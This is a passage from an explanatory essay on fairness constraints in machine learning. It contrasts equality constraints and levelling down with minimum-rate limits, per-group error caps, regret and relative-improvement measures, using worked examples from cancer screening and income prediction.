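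In November 2026, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog could provide the missing outside standard by publishing a maximum false-match rate for each group.

### The case against levelling down

A limit on each group's error does not require the groups to have equal error. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that such a limit is usually the right aim. They object to *levelling down*, making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else.

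They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first marks more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, marking more of them as high risk would produce too many false alarms, but a gap between the groups may remain. The developer could close it by marking some white patients as low risk instead. This would leave more white patients with undiagnosed cancer without helping any Black patients.

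Equality constraints encourage this because they limit the gap between the groups' rates without setting a minimum for either rate. A system that catches 60% of cancers in both groups satisfies the constraint, and so does one that catches 90% in both. When a developer also maximises accuracy, the way to close the gap that loses the least accuracy is to change the most uncertain predictions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

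Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn on the Adult income data. Requiring equal selection rates raised the rate for women but also lowered it for men. Requiring equal rates of correct negative predictions lowered the rate for women, which had been higher than the rate for men. Reports that give only the gap between groups do not show these losses.

### Minimum rate constraints

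Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which sets a minimum selection rate, precision or recall that every group must reach. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. Lowering a better-served group's rate does not help satisfy this constraint.

One test of a minimum selection rate used the Adult data, with separate cut-offs for men and women. As the minimum rose, women's selection rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Reaching full parity this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, because the model had to change predictions it was more confident about.

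One compromise gave women the selection rate they would have had under ordinary parity and left men's predictions alone. This kept more accuracy than ordinary parity, although a gap remained. All the curves use training data because the test results were noisier, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well the minimum rates would hold for new people.

The separate cut-offs let the developer raise women's selection rate without changing men's. A single model that can't use group membership may have to change both. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss for one group when it is necessary to help another, so moving from h2 to h3 in the three-model example isn't levelling down in their sense. B gains from the move, and no available model gives B that gain with a smaller loss for A.

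They don't say how high the minimum should be. They write that the preferable constraint is not self-evident and call for people to discuss acceptable harm in each setting, so the developer still has to choose γ.

### A floor on benefits or a ceiling on errors

Some lower limits on performance can be restated as upper limits on error. Requiring accuracy of at least 76% is the same as limiting error to 24%, and requiring recall of at least 90% is the same as limiting the false-negative rate to 10%.

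A floor on a group's selection rate can rule out decisions that a limit on its error allows. Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants in a group would repay a loan. A lender could refuse all 100 and still meet an error limit of 0.20. A floor on the selection rate would prevent this, as would a floor on recall. But a selection floor of 30% would force even a perfectly informed lender to approve at least 10 people who would default. The lender could always meet a selection floor by approving everyone, while it might be unable to meet a tight error limit.

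The better constraint depends on how decisions affect people. A floor on approvals can harm borrowers if it leads to loans they can't afford, and a limit on error may preserve discrimination if past outcomes reflect it.

Wilms and Heitz use a more general measure from earlier work that assigns a value to each combination of decision and outcome. In this example, an approved applicant who repays might count as +1, one who defaults as −1, and anyone refused as 0. Approving everyone would give an average of −0.6, refusing everyone would give 0, and perfect decisions would give 0.2. A floor on this average would reward useful approvals and penalise harmful ones, but someone would have to justify the values.

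### When the gap itself matters

Egalitarians reply that a limit on the worst group's error ignores the gap between groups. With γ = 0.24, group errors of 0.02 and 0.24 are as acceptable as 0.23 and 0.24. Strict egalitarians think the larger gap is bad in itself, even if closing it would help nobody. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can count the gap as a harm and still accept it when closing it would reduce welfare too much.

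The gap can also do harm when people compete for jobs or university places, because an advantage for one group reduces another group's chances. Meeting a minimum then isn't enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss college sport, where men's teams have often received far more money than women's. A college may be unable to fund every team at the men's level, so equal opportunity may require cutting the men's budget. Cancer screening is different, because detecting one patient's cancer does not normally prevent the system from detecting another's.

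Levelling down can also be a form of protest. During a lawsuit to stop same-sex couples from marrying, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the law. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure formally treated everyone equally but expressed contempt for Black residents.

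These arguments justify limiting the gap in particular settings, and a developer can add such a limit to the constrained problem. But equality constraints can bring back negative training weights and make every group do worse. The case for limiting error alone is stronger for a service such as medical screening, where accuracy for one group takes nothing from another.

### Groups that are not equally predictable

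A single limit also doesn't account for some groups being harder to predict than others. In the three-model example, the lowest possible error is 0.10 for A and 0.22 for B, so a limit of 0.22 allows A's error to be up to 0.12 above its minimum but requires B's to be at its minimum.

One remedy is to measure *regret*, the gap between a group's error and the lowest error that any available model can give it:

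regret_k(h) = ε_k(h) − ε_k(h*_k),

where h*_k is the best model for group k. Han and colleagues propose *relative improvement* instead. It compares the model with a simple baseline h0, such as predicting the average for everyone, and measures the share of the possible improvement that the group receives:

ρ_k(h) = (ε_k(h0) − ε_k(h)) / (ε_k(h0) − ε_k(h*_k)).

A group scores 100% if it gets its best model, 0% if it does only as well as the baseline, and below 0% if it does worse. Han and colleagues choose the model with the highest worst-group score.

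Suppose that the baseline has an error of 0.50 on both groups in the three-model example.

| Model | Error on A and B | Regret for A and B | Relative improvement for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.18 | 100%, 36% |
| h2 | 0.12, 0.24 | 0.02, 0.02 | 95%, 93% |
| h3 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.12, 0.00 | 70%, 100% |

Minimising the highest raw error selects h3, while minimising the highest regret selects h2. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gives a mixture that uses h2 fourteen times out of fifteen and h3 otherwise, and scores 93.3% for each group. The regret and relative-improvement criteria both reach roughly the compromise that a limit of 0.24 would give, without anyone choosing γ.

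A developer can also use these measures as limits. A maximum regret of 0.02 means limits of 0.12 on A and 0.24 on B, and a minimum relative improvement of 90% means limits of 0.14 and 0.248. Since bounded group loss already allows a different limit for each group, the training algorithm doesn't have to change.

### Predicting income in North Dakota

Regret and relative improvement can give very different results. Han and colleagues used a 2018 survey to predict the income of full-time workers in North Dakota from their age. Using age could reduce the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

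Minimising the highest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, meaning white workers would have been better off with a model that ignored age and predicted the average. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

The arithmetic explains the difference. Let the possible improvement be 100 units for non-white workers and 10 for white workers.

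| Aim | Improvement, white | Regret, white | Improvement, non-white | Regret, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest maximum regret | −7.4 | 17.4 | 82 | 18 |
| Highest minimum relative improvement | 5.7 | 4.3 | 57 | 43 |

Minimax regret makes the two losses nearly equal in absolute terms (the small difference comes from rounding). But 17.4 units is more than white workers could gain from any model, so they end up below the baseline. Relative improvement prevents this as long as the baseline is one of the available models. Choosing the baseline would give every group a score of 0%, so the best worst-group score can't be negative.

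Unequal predictability was common in the survey. Han and colleagues compared two groups in each of 400 cases, one for each combination of 50 states, two ways of dividing workers and four features. The groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. The model in each case used only one feature, so the figures may not apply to models with many inputs.

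### People bear actual errors

Han and colleagues show that relative improvement matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, in which each side gets the same share of its best possible gain. With two groups, it is the only rule that is efficient, treats the groups symmetrically, does not depend on the scale of each group's loss, and never makes a group worse off when new models become available, provided the other group's best possible error stays the same. With more than two groups, it needs the same kind of tie-breaking as lexicographic fairness, and the last condition must be modified.

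Ignoring scale is also the main weakness of relative improvement. In North Dakota, moving from minimax regret to relative improvement lowers loss by 13.1 units for each white worker and raises it by 25 for each non-white worker. Average loss therefore goes up unless white workers make up more than about two thirds of the workforce. People are affected by the mistakes a model makes about them, and a patient whose cancer is missed is no better off because the model achieved 95% of what was possible for their group.

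A model can have a relative improvement of 100% on a group and still have a high error on it. If the best available model has an error of 0.45 on the group and the baseline has 0.50, that model has zero regret and a relative improvement of 100%, but it would violate a limit of 0.24 on raw error.

The lowest achievable error also depends on earlier choices about data and equipment. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities and delayed their treatment for COVID-19. If a developer trained a model on such readings, the best possible error for those patients would be higher, so the same raw error would count as less regret. Under regret or relative improvement, the error caused by the faulty readings would be treated as unavoidable for that group, while a limit on raw error would give the developer a reason to replace the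 device.

Both relative measures are also harder to estimate because they depend on each group's best possible error. When a group is small, a model can fit its training data too closely and make that error look lower than it is. Relative improvement divides by the possible gain, which magnifies mistakes when the gain is small. If a group's error could fall only 0.01 below the baseline, misjudging the model's error by 0.005 changes the group's relative improvement by 50 percentage points.

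Han and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to which properties matter in a given setting. Relative improvement suits groups whose losses are hard to compare, such as regions with very different natural variation in a forecasting task. Raw error is the better unit for the limit when a mistake does the same harm to anyone. Regret helps check whether one group is giving up too much accuracy for another.
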